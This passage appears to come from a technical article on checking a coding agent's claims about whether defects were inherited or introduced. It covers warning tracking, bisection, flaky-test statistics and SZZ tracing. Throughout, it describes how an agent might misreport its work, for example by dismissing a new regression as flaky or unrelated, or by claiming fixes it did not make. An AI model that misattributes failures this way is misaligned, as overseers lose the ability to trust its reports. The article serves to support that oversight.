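A baseline run covers only behavior that some test checks. Static-analysis tools can extend the comparison by reading the code without running it and warning about suspicious patterns. The overseer runs the same tool on both snapshots and looks for warnings that appear only in the second. The hard part is deciding whether a warning in the new code is the same as one in the old code.

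Suppose the tool warns that the old invoice code opens a file on line 40 and never closes it. The agent adds ten lines higher up, and the warning moves to line 50. A comparison that matches warnings by line number would report one warning gone and one new, so the agent would seem to have introduced a defect that was already there.

Li and Yang (2022), in *Tracking the Evolution of Static Code Warnings*, studied the leading method for matching warnings, which tries four rules in order:

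- Exact matching requires the same type of warning, the same lines and the same class, method and variable names.
- Location-based matching uses the diff to work out where old lines have moved within a file, but the names must still agree.
- Snippet-based matching compares the text of the code that triggered the warning.
- Hash-based matching compares short codes calculated from the program text, which lets it find warnings in files that a developer has renamed or moved.

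The second rule would handle the unclosed file correctly. But if the agent moves the function to another file, renames it and edits its contents, all four rules may fail, and the old warning will then count as new. Java's anonymous classes cause a similar problem because they have no name in the source code. The compiler numbers them in order, so adding one can change the generated names of those after it.

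The method can also match the wrong pair. It accepts the first match it finds and removes both warnings from further comparison, even if one of them belonged with a different warning. If it matches a new warning with an old one that has disappeared, a problem the agent introduced will look inherited.

To measure the errors, Li and Yang labeled 3,451 warnings by hand, drawn from two analysis tools and four large open-source projects, including Kafka and Spring Boot. When the existing method classified a warning as removed or newly introduced, it was right 64.4% of the time. Li and Yang then built StaticTracker, a tool that detects moved and renamed code, handles unstable names and chooses the best overall set of pairs. It was right 90.3% of the time on the same warnings and 90.2% in a separate evaluation on 2,014 commits. These percentages combine removed and new warnings, so the accuracy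 for new warnings alone may be higher or lower.

StaticTracker was less reliable at recognizing repairs. In the separate evaluation, only 69.9% of the warnings it classified as fixed by developers really were. A warning can also disappear because someone deleted the code, so an agent's claim to have fixed an old problem needs more support than a shorter list of warnings. Since many warnings are false alarms, even a warning correctly identified as new is only a reason to inspect the code.

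### Checking whether a known bug was already there

Sometimes an overseer already knows about a bug, perhaps because someone fixed it later, and wants to find out whether the baseline contained it. Paina and colleagues had to answer this question for bugs in 20 repositories. They took snapshots of the repositories at the start of 2025, collected the bugs that developers fixed over the next 18 months, and kept those already present in the snapshots.

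They first traced the lines changed by each fix back to the snapshot, allowing for renamed files and shifted lines. This left 3,345 candidate bugs. For each one, a coding agent with access to the full project history had to identify the commit that created the conditions for the bug and check whether that commit was an ancestor of the snapshot, meaning part of the history leading up to it. The command "git merge-base --is-ancestor" checks this exactly, without relying on dates.

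If the commit is an ancestor of the baseline, the conditions for the bug already existed there. The agent still had to look for an input that would have triggered the bug at the time, which it could test by running the old code. If the commit is not an ancestor, the bug probably came later, but this does not prove that the coding agent introduced it. A colleague may have written the commit before the session and merged it while the agent was working. Developers can also copy a commit from one line of history to another, which gives the copy a different identifier, so the baseline may already contain the same code in another commit.

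The instructions therefore required the agent to search the whole snapshot before saying that some code was absent. They also warned it not to treat the later fix as evidence of what the older code contained, because a fix made months later may mention functions and options that did not exist at the time of the snapshot.

The check removed about a quarter of the candidates, and merging duplicates left 2,457 bugs. Paina and colleagues then had another agent review them all, and it judged 209 (8.5%) to be incorrect. It rejected some because the bug had appeared after the snapshot, and others because the record described no real defect or gave the wrong location. A human review of 100 of the bugs rejected 12. The agent had rejected 17 of the same 100, but the two reviews had only 6 rejections in common. Overall, they agreed on 83 of the 100 bugs, compared with about 75 expected by chance.

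The original instructions required the agent to keep a bug unless it could cite specific evidence against it, because the researchers preferred a few wrong records to losing real bugs. An overseer who judged a coding agent by the same rule would tend to classify doubtful bugs as inherited, and so excuse the agent.

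## How does bisection find the change that broke something, and how often is it wrong?

Running the date-format test before and after the session shows that the agent broke the dates on printed invoices, but not which of its edits broke them. Bisection can find the edit by running the same test on snapshots taken during the session. The overseer starts with an older snapshot on which the test passes and a newer one on which it fails, tests a snapshot halfway between them, and keeps the half in which the result changes.

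*BISCEPTER* (Gao, Wüst and colleagues, 2026) describes the search with two markers, g and b. g is the latest snapshot found to be good, and b is the earliest found to be bad, so the change that broke the test lies after g and no later than b. The search tests the middle snapshot between them, which becomes the new g if it passes or the new b if it fails. The search ends when g and b are neighbors, and b is then the first bad snapshot. Each test halves the number of candidates, so a history of n changes needs about log2(n) tests.

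Suppose the overseer saved a checkpoint, a snapshot of all the files, after each of the agent's 64 edits. The date-format test passes on the baseline (checkpoint 0) and fails on checkpoint 64. The overseer doesn't yet know that edit 41 changed the shared date function.

| Test | Checkpoint | Result | Edits that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | pass | 33 to 64 |
| 2 | 48 | fail | 33 to 48 |
| 3 | 40 | pass | 41 to 48 |
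| 4 | 44 | fail | 41 to 44 |
| 5 | 42 | fail | 41 and 42 |
| 6 | 41 | fail | 41 |

Six tests are enough because 64 is 2 to the sixth power. A thousand edits would need only ten.

Git's "bisect" command chooses the middle snapshot, and "git bisect run" automates the search by running a script on each snapshot Git chooses. According to Linaro, which develops software for Arm processors, Git marks a snapshot as good if the script ends with exit code 0 and as bad if it ends with another code. Git reserves code 125 for snapshots that the script could not test.

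Testing one snapshot of a large program can mean rebuilding all of it, so Gao and colleagues built a tool to reduce the number of tests. Ordinary bisection treats every commit as equally likely to have introduced the bug. In 8,172 bug reports from the compiler GCC, the Linux kernel and the database MariaDB, half of the bug-introducing commits were in the newest 0.69% of the history. The tool therefore uses past bugs to estimate where the bug-introducing commit is, and splits the history so that each half is equally likely to contain it. In simulations in which every test gave the right answer, this cut the average search from 17.12 tests to 12.73. It can also take more tests than ordinary bisection. A GCC bug that went unreported for seven years took 21 tests instead of 17.

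In GCC's history of more than 200,000 commits, 0.69% is about 1,500 commits, so this figure doesn't show that a new failure probably comes from the latest session.

### When bisection adds to a baseline run

The baseline run already shows whether today's session caused a failure. Bisection becomes useful when several sessions or agents have changed the code since the test last passed. With eight sessions of 64 edits each, running the test on three end-of-session snapshots identifies the session that caused the failure, and six more runs identify the edit. An overseer who only needs to know which agent should repair the failure can stop after the first three.

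Bisection can also search the history before the baseline. The tax test was already failing when today's session began, and bisecting the earlier history would show whether the same agent broke it last week. In one of Cuadron and Gupta's chains of 20 requests, five runs of the test would be enough to find the request that caused an old failure.

Knowing the exact edit also lets the overseer keep the session's other edits. If edit 41 alone broke the dates, the agent can redo that edit, and the overseer doesn't have to revert the other 63.

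### The assumptions behind the search

Bisection is reliable if the test changes from pass to fail only once, every snapshot bisection tries can run, and the test detects the same defect in all of them.

Wang and Hong (2025), in *Time Travel*, point out that real histories can go from good to bad and back to good. An agent's session can easily do the same. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) examined five sessions in which an agent at some point wrote exactly the developers' fix. Each intermediate version passed the full test suite, but a later edit spoiled or overwrote the fix.

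Suppose edit 20 broke the date format, edit 36 repaired it and edit 41 broke it again. The test now fails at checkpoint 32, so bisection searches the first 32 edits and ends at edit 20. That edit did break the test, but the agent later repaired it, and the present failure comes from edit 41. If the test takes only a few seconds, the overseer can run it on all 64 checkpoints to find every change in the result.

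Snapshots that can't run are another likely problem, because an agent often leaves the program broken between two edits, for example by renaming a function in one and updating the code that calls it in the next. If the overseer's script records the resulting crash as a failed test, bisection may end at the harmless renaming. The Linux kernel documentation's *Bisecting a regression* tells developers to skip a snapshot that fails to build for an unrelated reason. But if the change that caused the defect is among the skipped snapshots, bisection can only narrow the answer to a range.

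As with a baseline run, the overseer should run the same version of the test on every checkpoint and compare the failure signatures, so that the test detects the same defect each time.

A single wrong test result is enough to make bisection identify the wrong change. If the test passes on a snapshot that contains the defect, the search moves to newer snapshots and ends at a change that is too recent. If the test fails for an unrelated reason on a snapshot without the defect, the search moves to older snapshots and ends at a change that is too early. When the history covers several sessions, either error can shift the blame to the wrong session.

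Longer searches have more chances to go wrong. If each result is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all six results in the example will be right 74% of the time, and all the results in a 17-test search will be right 42% of the time. Probabilistic bisection, which treats each result as uncertain evidence, can recover from some wrong results.

### Error rates in the Linux kernel

Google's syzbot system has bisected Linux kernel bugs automatically since 2019. It finds the bugs by fuzzing, which means running large numbers of generated programs until one crashes the kernel. Where possible, it saves a short program that reproduces the crash. To bisect a bug, syzbot first confirms that this program still crashes the kernel version where it found the bug. It then goes back one release at a time until the crash disappears, and bisects the commits between the last two releases it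 tried.

*How Well Industry-Level Cause Bisection Works in Real-World* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared syzbot's results for 1,070 bugs with the commits that developers named as the cause when they fixed the bugs. Syzbot found the right commit for 364 bugs (34%), gave a wrong answer for 438 (41%) and gave no answer for 268 (25%). When it gave an answer, it was right about 45% of the time. Gu and colleagues also checked a sample of 90 of the developers' labels and found only four wrong.

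Gu and colleagues used these labels to work out whether each tested snapshot should have contained the bug, and so found the first wrong result in each log. In 50.0% of the 706 failures, the crash program did not trigger a bug that was present. In another 30.2%, the kernel crashed although the bug was absent. Most of the remaining failures came from syzbot's limits on running time and on how old a release it would test.

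Gu and colleagues examined 30 of the missed bugs by hand, and 16 involved race conditions, in which the outcome depends on the timing of parallel operations. In other cases, the compiler, the kernel's configuration or the surrounding code differed between versions. The false alarms arose mostly because syzbot counts any crash as the bug it is looking for. They reproduced 35 of these false alarms and traced at least 29 to unrelated bugs.

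Syzbot sends its result to the developers of the commit it identifies, so a wrong answer can misdirect the repair. For 70% of the bugs with a correct result, the people it notified included the author of the eventual fix, compared with 25% of the bugs with an incorrect result. The median time to a fix was 5 days after a correct result and 13 days after an incorrect one. Some of that difference may be because simple bugs are easier both to bisect and to fix.

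### Adapting the crash program to older code

*Meerkat* (Bursey, Sendner and colleagues, 2026) tested syzbot's bisection tool on 150 bugs found since 2022, after checking the developers' labels by hand and correcting some. The tool identified the right commit for 53 bugs (35%). The paper's own tool, also called Meerkat, did so for 87 (58%), and its median running time was only eight minutes longer. Both percentages exclude 50 other bugs that none of the tested tools could reproduce. Counting those as failures lowers the rates to 26.5% and 43.5%.

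Unlike syzbot's tool, Meerkat ignores crashes that don't match the original bug, tries every crash program syzbot has saved for the bug, and alters those programs to suit older kernel versions. Bursey and colleagues tested several combinations of these changes.

| Tool | Correct results out of 150 |
|---|---|
| Syzbot's tool | 53 |
| Ignoring unrelated crashes, with one crash program | 55 |
| Ignoring unrelated crashes, with all saved programs | 62 |
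| Ignoring unrelated crashes, with one program that it can alter | 72 |
| Meerkat, with all three improvements | 87 |

To recognize an unrelated crash, Meerkat compares each crash's type and location with those of the original. If the names of the crashing functions differ, it compares the stack traces and accepts a match when they are at least 80% similar. On its own, this improvement added only two correct results, although unrelated bugs had misled syzbot's tool in 27 cases. An unrelated crash often stops the kernel before the original bug can appear, so ignoring the crash prevents a false alarm but doesn't reveal whether the original bug is there.

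Altering the crash programs helped most, and a bug in the kernel's Bluetooth code shows why. When the kernel registers a Bluetooth device, it allocates memory for the device's name and crashes if this allocation fails. The allocation for the name is the 20th, so Syzbot's crash program triggers the bug by making the 20th memory allocation fail.

The program did not crash kernel versions from before September 2023, so syzbot's tool identified a change from that month to how the kernel organizes background work as the cause. That change was unrelated to the bug, but it removed a memory allocation that came before the one for the name. In older versions, the allocation for the name is therefore the 21st, so the program made the wrong allocation fail, and the kernel handled that failure safely. Those versions also have the bug, and a program that makes the 21st allocation fail can trigger it.

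Meerkat looks for such variations automatically. It changes an argument in a crash program, or adds or removes a system call, which is a request from a program to the kernel. It uses only the kinds of system call that appear in the saved programs, so the variants stay close to the faulty code. Meerkat spends up to ten minutes on each commit and keeps useful variants for the next one. After this search, it runs the crash programs repeatedly on the newest version that seemed free of the bug, in case the bug is present but hard to trigger. These repeated runs produced 12 of the 87 correct results.

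Bursey and colleagues spent 300 hours examining the 63 cases in which Meerkat failed. In 29, the code around the bug had changed too much, or the check that detects the bug did not exist yet. Many of the checks that turn a silent error into a visible crash are part of the kernel, so an older kernel that lacks the check can contain the bug without showing any sign of it. Bisection then ends at the commit that added the check.

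Other crashes interfered in 19 cases, and the bug appeared too irregularly in 7. Another 7 ran out of time because some kernel versions failed to start, and Meerkat never reproduced the last bug.

Bursey and colleagues conclude that Meerkat is approaching the practical limits of bisection by running code, because it is hard to move a modern check into an old kernel or to repair everything else that crashes there. The argument is plausible for a tool that has to finish within 12 hours without human help. But it depends on how much effort that work takes, which a capable coding agent might reduce.

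### Looking for the bug's logic

*SymBisect* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2024) checks old kernels for a bug without running them. It uses symbolic execution, which follows a program's code with unknowns in place of actual inputs. A solver then checks whether any values of those unknowns would cause the error. The tool runs the crash program once, on the version where syzbot found the bug, to identify which parts of the code matter.

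One of their examples is an overflow, in which a calculated size is too large for the variable that stores it. Let a be the memory needed for a table's index, b the memory needed for its entries, and M the largest number that a 32-bit variable can hold. The older code created a table only if a + b was less than M − 4096, while the overflow requires b to be greater than M. Since a can't be negative, no values satisfy both conditions, so the solver finds the bug impossible. A later commit removed the check, leaving only the condition that b is greater than M. The solver can satisfy that condition, so this commit introduced the bug. Syzbot's bisection went too far back because its crash program triggered an unrelated bug in the older versions.

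Zhang and colleagues found that their tool correctly judged whether a kernel version contained a given bug for 90.7% of 645 combinations of bug and version, compared with 76.9% for syzbot. Their tool found the exact commit for 24 of 32 bugs (75%), and syzbot found it for 16 (50%). The rates for exact commits are lower because one wrong judgment about a version can make the whole search fail.

The 75% is not directly comparable with Meerkat's 58%, because the two studies used different bugs and syzbot also did better on Zhang and colleagues' sample. Symbolic execution can report a bug that could never occur, because it treats a value as unknown when the kernel sets it elsewhere. It can also run out of time before it reaches the faulty code. According to Bursey and colleagues, the tool handles only certain memory errors and can't deal with bugs that depend on timing.

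### When an agent names the commit

A coding agent may also claim that a particular commit caused a failure. In *SWE-Time*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents can identify such commits. They gave 15 agents 631 regression reports from 49 repositories, each with the project's history up to that point. The agents could run old versions and write their own tests. The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, named the right commit in 61.2% of cases, and the weakest in 23.5%. An overseer should therefore check a named commit before acting on it.

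Checking whether a named commit broke something is much easier than finding that commit, because it takes only a baseline run on the commit's parent, the snapshot just before it. Xiao and colleagues confirmed their reference answers this way, with repeated runs, so they did not have to assume that the result switched only once across the rest of the history.

Wang and Hong replaced the test with a language model that reads the changes at each step and decides whether the snapshot is good or bad. They counted a search as successful only if every decision was right. OpenAI's o1-mini succeeded in 23 of 31 searches, and a version of DeepSeek-Coder-V2 that they had trained for the task succeeded in 25. These results don't show that the training helped, because the sample is too small and the two models are different. Both models did worst on changes to error handling and startup checks, where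 a small edit can easily alter the program's behavior.

### From the kernel to an agent's session

None of these studies measured how often bisection is wrong within a coding agent's session, so applying their figures to one is an inference. Gu and colleagues expect their conclusions to hold to some degree outside the kernel, because other software also has bugs that are hard to reproduce or to tell apart. But bisection is probably wrong less often in a typical session than in the kernel.

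Bisecting a session with 64 checkpoints takes six tests, while syzbot tested an average of 16 commits per bug, plus several releases. The overseer can run every checkpoint in the same saved environment, which avoids problems with old compilers and kernels that won't start. Most project tests also give the same result each time and check for a specific value, such as the date on an invoice, whereas syzbot accepts any crash. These differences reduce the two problems that caused most of syzbot's failures. They help less if the failing test is flaky, like the upload test, or if the agent upgraded a library during the session.

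The history of a single session is also simpler, because one agent's checkpoints form a single line. Kernel engineers at Oracle describe bisections that ended at commits that were obviously not the cause, apparently because of merges, which combine separate lines of development. If several agents work in parallel and someone merges their changes, this advantage disappears, and two changes that work separately may fail together.

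However, kernel developers intend each commit to be a complete change, while a checkpoint can capture an agent halfway through one, so snapshots that can't run and tests that switch between pass and fail may be more common in agent sessions than in the kernel's history. Saving a checkpoint only when the agent finishes a step and the program runs would avoid many of these problems, but bisection would then identify a group of edits instead of a single one.

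The Linux kernel documentation recommends confirming a bisection's result by reverting the suspected commit on the latest code and testing again. For the invoice program, the overseer would undo edit 41 in a copy of the finished files and rerun the date-format test. If the test passes, the failure depends on that edit. If it still fails, the bisection may have gone wrong, or another edit may also be breaking the test. If edit 41 can't be undone separately because later edits depend on it, the overseer can still compare the checkpoints just before and after it, repeating both runs to rule out a chance result.

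## How do flaky tests distort the verdict, and how many runs correct it?

The upload test in the invoice program fails on some runs with or without the agent's change, so a single baseline run can mislead the overseer. Suppose the test fails 10% of the time on any version, independently on each run. If the overseer runs it once on the baseline and once on the finished files, the chance that it passes on the baseline and fails on the finished files is 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. This looks like a regression, although the agent did nothing to the upload code. In a project with 20 such tests, at least one will show this pattern 85% of the time.

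The risk is much higher when the overseer is checking a failure that the agent has already reported. The test has already failed on the finished files, so the verdict depends only on the baseline. A single baseline run would pass 90% of the time, contradicting a true claim that the agent inherited the defect.

The opposite error is to dismiss a real regression as flakiness. Suppose the agent's change breaks uploads completely, so the test now fails every time. Because the test also failed occasionally before, the agent may call the new failure flaky. There is a 10% chance that the one baseline run fails too, which would seem to confirm that nothing changed.

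Agents and developers also use "flaky" and "unrelated" interchangeably. *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch?* (2026) separates them, because a failure unrelated to a change can be real and repeatable. The inherited tax failure is an example. An overseer can check for flakiness by rerunning the test on the finished files, where a flaky test should sometimes pass, and can check for an inherited failure by running the test on the baseline, where the failure should also appear.

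### How common flaky failures are

In *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*, Ge and Zhang (2026) collected about 4.9 million builds from 1,960 open-source Java projects between September 2023 and August 2024. A build here is one run of a project's automated checks, usually including its tests. Developers reran 52,610 of these builds, not counting reruns that GitHub's approval rules required, and 67.73% of those both passed and failed on the same code. About half the projects had at least one such build.

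The 67.73% covers only builds that developers reran, and they mostly rerun builds they already suspect, so it isn't the share of all failures that are flaky. Flaky builds make up about 0.7% of all builds, which is a minimum because nobody reran the rest. Flaky tests, network problems and trouble fetching libraries were among the most common causes of flaky builds.

Tests written by agents may be flaky more often than tests written by people. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) scanned tests for code patterns that can cause flakiness and flagged 43.5% of agents' tests on average, compared with 30.1% of people's. Agents more often used random values and files on disk. Many flagged tests never fail at random, so the percentages are not flakiness rates. But a test the agent wrote during the session has no record of past runs, so an overseer shouldn't assume that it is stable.

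A test's history in other projects doesn't settle whether it is flaky in this one either. In *Cross-Project Flakiness*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 649 projects in OpenStack, a collection of cloud-computing software, and found 1,105 tests that were flaky in some projects but stable in others.

### How many runs to make

Repeating the test on both snapshots sharply reduces false accusations. Suppose the overseer blames the agent only if n new runs on the baseline all pass and n new runs on the finished files all fail. For the upload test, the chance of a false accusation is then (0.9 × 0.1)ⁿ, which is 9% for one run on each snapshot, 0.8% for two and 0.07% for three.

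This rule is too strict for a test that was already flaky. Even if the agent had broken uploads completely, all three baseline runs would pass only 73% of the time, and otherwise the rule would give no verdict. The rule would also miss most changes that make a test fail more often but not always.

Confirming that a flaky failure is old takes more runs, because the overseer has to see it happen on the baseline. If the test fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3/p.

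| Failure rate on the baseline | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Rare failures are very hard to confirm. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) points out that a thousand runs have less than a 10% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs. It recommends a few reruns for routine checks and many more for tests with a history of flakiness. If 29 baseline runs all pass, the overseer can conclude that the old failure rate was probably below 10%, but not that it was zero.

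These calculations assume independent runs, but flaky failures often come in groups. *Systemic Flakiness* (2025) studies flaky tests that fail together. If a network is down for ten minutes, every run in that time may fail, and the overseer learns only about one outage. In Ge and Zhang's data, 29% of the flaky builds needed more than one rerun before the result changed, and some needed 20.

Stored results can have the same effect. Google's build system stores and reuses the output of each step (Kondareddy, Azad et al., 2025, *Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction*). If a compiler occasionally produces a faulty file, immediate reruns reuse that file and fail again, so the failure looks permanent. Runs spaced apart in time are more likely to show that it isn't. An overseer should alternate runs between the two snapshots, so that an outage affects both, and repeat some of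 the runs hours later without stored build results.

### When a flaky test becomes flakier

Suppose the agent's change slows down uploads, and the upload test now fails 30% of the time instead of 10%. The agent inherited the flakiness but introduced the additional failures. One run before the change and one after it can't show this, so the overseer has to compare the failure rates over many runs of each version.

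With 20 runs on each snapshot, a typical result would be 2 failures on the baseline and 6 on the finished files. This is weak evidence that the failure rate rose, because if it hadn't changed, chance alone would put at least 6 of the 8 failures on the finished files about 12% of the time. With 100 runs on each snapshot and the same proportions, that probability falls below 0.1%.

A standard approximation gives the number of runs needed on each snapshot, where p₁ is the old failure rate and p₂ the new one:

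n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The factor 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the change and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 10% to 30% takes about 60 runs on each snapshot, and detecting a rise from 10% to 15% takes nearly 700. The overseer should choose the number of runs in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look bad for the agent would raise the false alarm rate above 5%.

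### A flaky test can still reveal a real fault

In *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures*, Haben, Habchi and colleagues (2023) measured the harm that ignoring all flaky tests would do in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. They studied 10,000 consecutive builds from nine months of 2022. When a Chromium test fails, the system reruns it up to five times. If any rerun passes, the system labels the test flaky for that build and ignores the failure. If every rerun fails, the build fails, and the researchers counted the test as having revealed a fault.

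Of the 2,343 tests that revealed a fault in at least one build, 897 (38.3%) were flaky in another build. In 1,766 of the 2,415 failing builds (73%), every test that revealed a fault had been flaky at some other time, so developers who ignored all tests with a record of flakiness would have had no warning from the suite.

Some of these faults may not be real. A test that fails half the time will fail six times in a row in about 1.6% of cases, and Chromium had an average of 178 flaky tests per build. Haben and colleagues acknowledge that some tests may have needed more reruns. Mistaking flaky failures for faults would inflate the overlap between flaky tests and tests that reveal faults.

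They also trained a model to recognize flaky tests from the words in their source code, a popular method in earlier research. When the model labeled a failure flaky, it was right 99.2% of the time, but it also labeled 1,768 of the 2,320 real faults (76.2%) flaky. The high precision means little because the evaluation had 217,503 flaky failures, so labeling every failure flaky would have been right 98.9% of the time.

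Training the model on individual failures instead of tests reduced the share of faults it missed to 20.3%, but the model then labeled about 19,000 flaky failures as real. Adding each test's running time and history of flakiness cut those false alarms to about 2,800 but raised the share of missed faults to 42.3%. An agent that dismisses a failure because the test "is known to be flaky" is reasoning much like the original model, and may be just as wrong.

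The test's history is still useful if the overseer also reruns the test. If the upload test used to fail 10% of the time and now fails six times in a row, the chance of that at the old failure rate is one in a million. The record of occasional failures is then evidence against calling the new failure flaky, unless a single outage affected several of the runs.

### How many runs each bisection step needs

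One wrong test result can lead bisection to the wrong edit, so each step has to be more reliable than the search as a whole. For a seven-step search to be right 95% of the time, each step has to be right about 99.3% of the time.

The number of runs needed depends on whether a pass or a failure can be wrong. If the test always fails when the defect is present, but also fails 10% of the time without it, one pass shows that a checkpoint doesn't have the defect. Three failures in a row would happen only 0.1% of the time without the defect, so three runs are enough. If the test never fails without the defect, and fails 10% of the time with it, one failure proves that the defect is there, but the overseer needs 47 passes in a row before treating a checkpoint as good.

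The developer davecturner had to search about a thousand commits for the cause of a failure that occurred about once in 2,700 runs. If he had accepted a commit as good after 2,700 passes, the whole search would have taken a couple of days, and each bad commit he tested would still have had a 37% chance of passing every run. When a bad commit passes, ordinary bisection discards the half of the history that contains the defect, and later results can't correct the mistake.

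### Updating the odds after each run

Probabilistic bisection avoids this by giving every edit a prior probability of being responsible before any tests, then updating all the probabilities after each run. The overseer applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each edit's probability by the chance of seeing the latest result if that edit were responsible, then dividing by the sum of these products so that the probabilities add up to 1.

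Suppose one of four edits raised the upload test's failure rate from 10% to 40%, and the overseer considers each equally likely to be the one responsible. The test fails at checkpoint 2, the snapshot saved after edit 2. The failure rate at that snapshot is 40% if edit 1 or 2 is responsible and 10% if edit 3 or 4 is.

| Responsible edit | Prior | Chance of this failure | Product | New probability |
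|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.100 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.100 | 40% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 10% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 10% |

The products add up to 0.25, and dividing each by 0.25 gives the last column. Ordinary bisection would have ruled out edits 3 and 4 completely.

The next run should divide the remaining probability as evenly as possible. Checkpoint 1 splits it 40% to 60%, while checkpoint 2 would split it 80% to 20%, so the overseer tests checkpoint 1. If the test fails there too, the probability that edit 1 caused the failure rises to 73%. If a later run contradicts these results, the probabilities shift back.

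The tool *Git Bayesect* (hauntsaninja, 2026) chooses the snapshot whose result should reduce the remaining uncertainty the most. Its choice is often close to an even split, but the tool also takes into account that a pass and a failure may not be equally informative.

The tool represents each unknown failure rate by a Beta distribution, which works like a count of earlier failures and passes. If the counts start at 1 failure and 9 passes, the estimated rate is 10%. After 3 more failures and 7 more passes, the counts are 4 and 16, and the estimate is 20%. The tool compares candidate edits by how well separate failure rates before and after each edit explain all the results so far. It still assumes that runs are independent and that the failure rate changes only once.

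The prior can include other evidence, such as which files an edit touched. The distances Gao and colleagues measured between bug reports and bug-introducing commits could also serve as a prior, although their tool treats every test result as correct.

### Google's results

Google developed its version of this method because it doesn't run every test on every change, so a new failure may come from any of several changes. *Flake Aware Culprit Finding* (Henderson, Dorward and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a working version sometimes fails but a broken one never passes, so a pass clears that version and everything before it. After a failure, the later versions keep some probability of being the culprit, because a probability that drops to zero "can never recover" (Dorward, Johnston and colleagues, 2021, *Flake-Aware Culprit Finding*).

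The method also includes the possibility that no change is responsible and the original failure was flaky. An agent makes the same claim when it says that a failure was flaky and unrelated to its change. In Google's evaluation, about 40% of the breakages were flaky. Starting from that figure, one more failure of a test that flakes 10% of the time would raise the probability of a real cause from 60% to 94%, because 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 0.94.

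Henderson and colleagues used 13,600 test breakages to compare several versions of their method with ordinary bisection and bisection with retries, which repeats each test and accepts a failure only if every run fails. Every version of their method was more accurate overall than every version of bisection. The gap was small when a change really had broken the test, with 97.5% accuracy for the version Google uses and about 96.1% for bisection with one run per step. The larger gain came from recognizing flaky failures that no change had caused.

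Bisection with one run per step needed the fewest test runs overall, followed by Google's version and then bisection with retries. When there was a real cause, though, bisection with either one or two runs per step needed fewer runs than Google's version. Dorward and colleagues add that bisection with retries may be more efficient when building the program takes much longer than testing it, because their method has to build more versions.

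The comparison may favor Google's method, because Google built the dataset from answers proposed by a production system based on that method. Google verified these answers thoroughly, rerunning the test at least eight times on both the suspected version and the one before it, and repeating the check 17 hours later.

In the 2025 paper, Kondareddy and colleagues report a manual check of more than 250 changes that Google had automatically reverted during a trial. The system had identified the wrong change in five cases, so it was right about 98% of the time. Google normally reverts a change automatically only if the system has attributed at least ten broken tests or builds to it. The 98% may therefore be too high for a change linked to only one broken test, which is closer to an overseer's usual situation.

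### Making the failure happen on purpose

*Taking Time Out of TOCTOU* (2026) tested both approaches on a harder problem, security bugs that an attacker can exploit only by changing a file at the right moment. One test searched 19 commits for the one that fixed such a bug in runc, a program that starts software containers. The attack worked about 20% of the time on vulnerable versions. Bisection found the fix in none of 10 searches with one attempt per commit, but in all 10 with up to 50 attempts per commit.

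The paper also calculates a lower bound on the number of attempts needed by any method that learns only from whether each attempt succeeds. Identifying one of 19 commits with 95% accuracy takes about 3.75 bits of information, and each attempt supplies at most 0.116 bits, so the search needs more than 32 attempts on average. Bayesian methods can use the available information well, but this limit still applies to them, and they don't always need the fewest attempts. In another set of searches for the same fix, bisection with retries needed a median of 36 attempts and Git Bayesect 165. For a rarer bug that the attack triggered 4% of the time, Git Bayesect needed 398 attempts and bisection with retries 475.

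The alternative is to control the timing. The paper's tool, Chronos, pauses the program just before it uses the file, makes the attacker's change, and lets the program continue. With this control, one attempt per commit was enough, and all 27 bisections found the commit identified in the projects' records. The runc search took six attempts, including one at each end of the range.

An overseer could do something similar with the upload test, which fails when old code looks for a file before it arrives. If the overseer holds back the file until the code has looked for it, the baseline should fail every time, and one run would show that the agent inherited the defect. This only works if the overseer knows why the test is flaky. The run wouldn't show whether the agent's change made the bad timing more common, so the overseer would still have to compare failure rates under normal conditions.

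## Can a bug be traced to its origin from the change that fixed it?

Bisection needs a test that runs on old versions of the code, but often nobody has written one, or the old versions no longer build. If someone has already fixed the bug, the fix suggests which code was wrong, and the project's history records where that code came from. In 2005, Jacek Śliwerski, Thomas Zimmermann and Andreas Zeller proposed a way to automate this tracing. Their method, which other researchers named SZZ after them, reads the history without running the project's code.

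Suppose the owner of the invoice program has just fixed the tax function, which had rounded the tax on each line of an invoice instead of rounding the total. Before the fix, the function had five lines of code.

| Line | Code | Last changed by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `def tax(invoice):` | commit A, the first version |
| 2 | `total = 0` | commit A |
| 3 | `for item in invoice.lines:` | commit A |
| 4 | `total += round(item.price * item.rate, 2)` | commit B, "Round tax to cents" |
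| 5 | `return total` | commit A |

The fix changes line 4 to `total += item.price * item.rate` and line 5 to `return round(total, 2)`. SZZ then takes four steps.

1. Compare the fix with the snapshot just before it.
2. List the lines the fix deleted. Git treats a changed line as a deletion plus an addition, so the list contains lines 4 and 5.
3. Ask Git which commit last changed each of those lines, using the command "git blame" on the snapshot before the fix. The answer is commit B for line 4 and commit A for line 5.
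4. Treat A and B as suspects. The original method also drops most commits made after someone reported the bug, since they came too late to cause it.

Commit B is the bug-introducing commit because it added the rounding to line 4. Commit A is a false suspect, since returning the total was not a mistake and the fix changed line 5 only to move the rounding there.

To judge an attribution claim, the overseer checks whether the suspect commits are in the history before the baseline. Here both are, so the defect is inherited whichever one introduced it.

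However, "git blame" finds the last commit that changed a line, which may not be the one that introduced the bug. If the agent had added a space to line 4 during its session, SZZ would flag that change as a possible source of the bug, even though it only affected formatting.

### Precision, recall and F1

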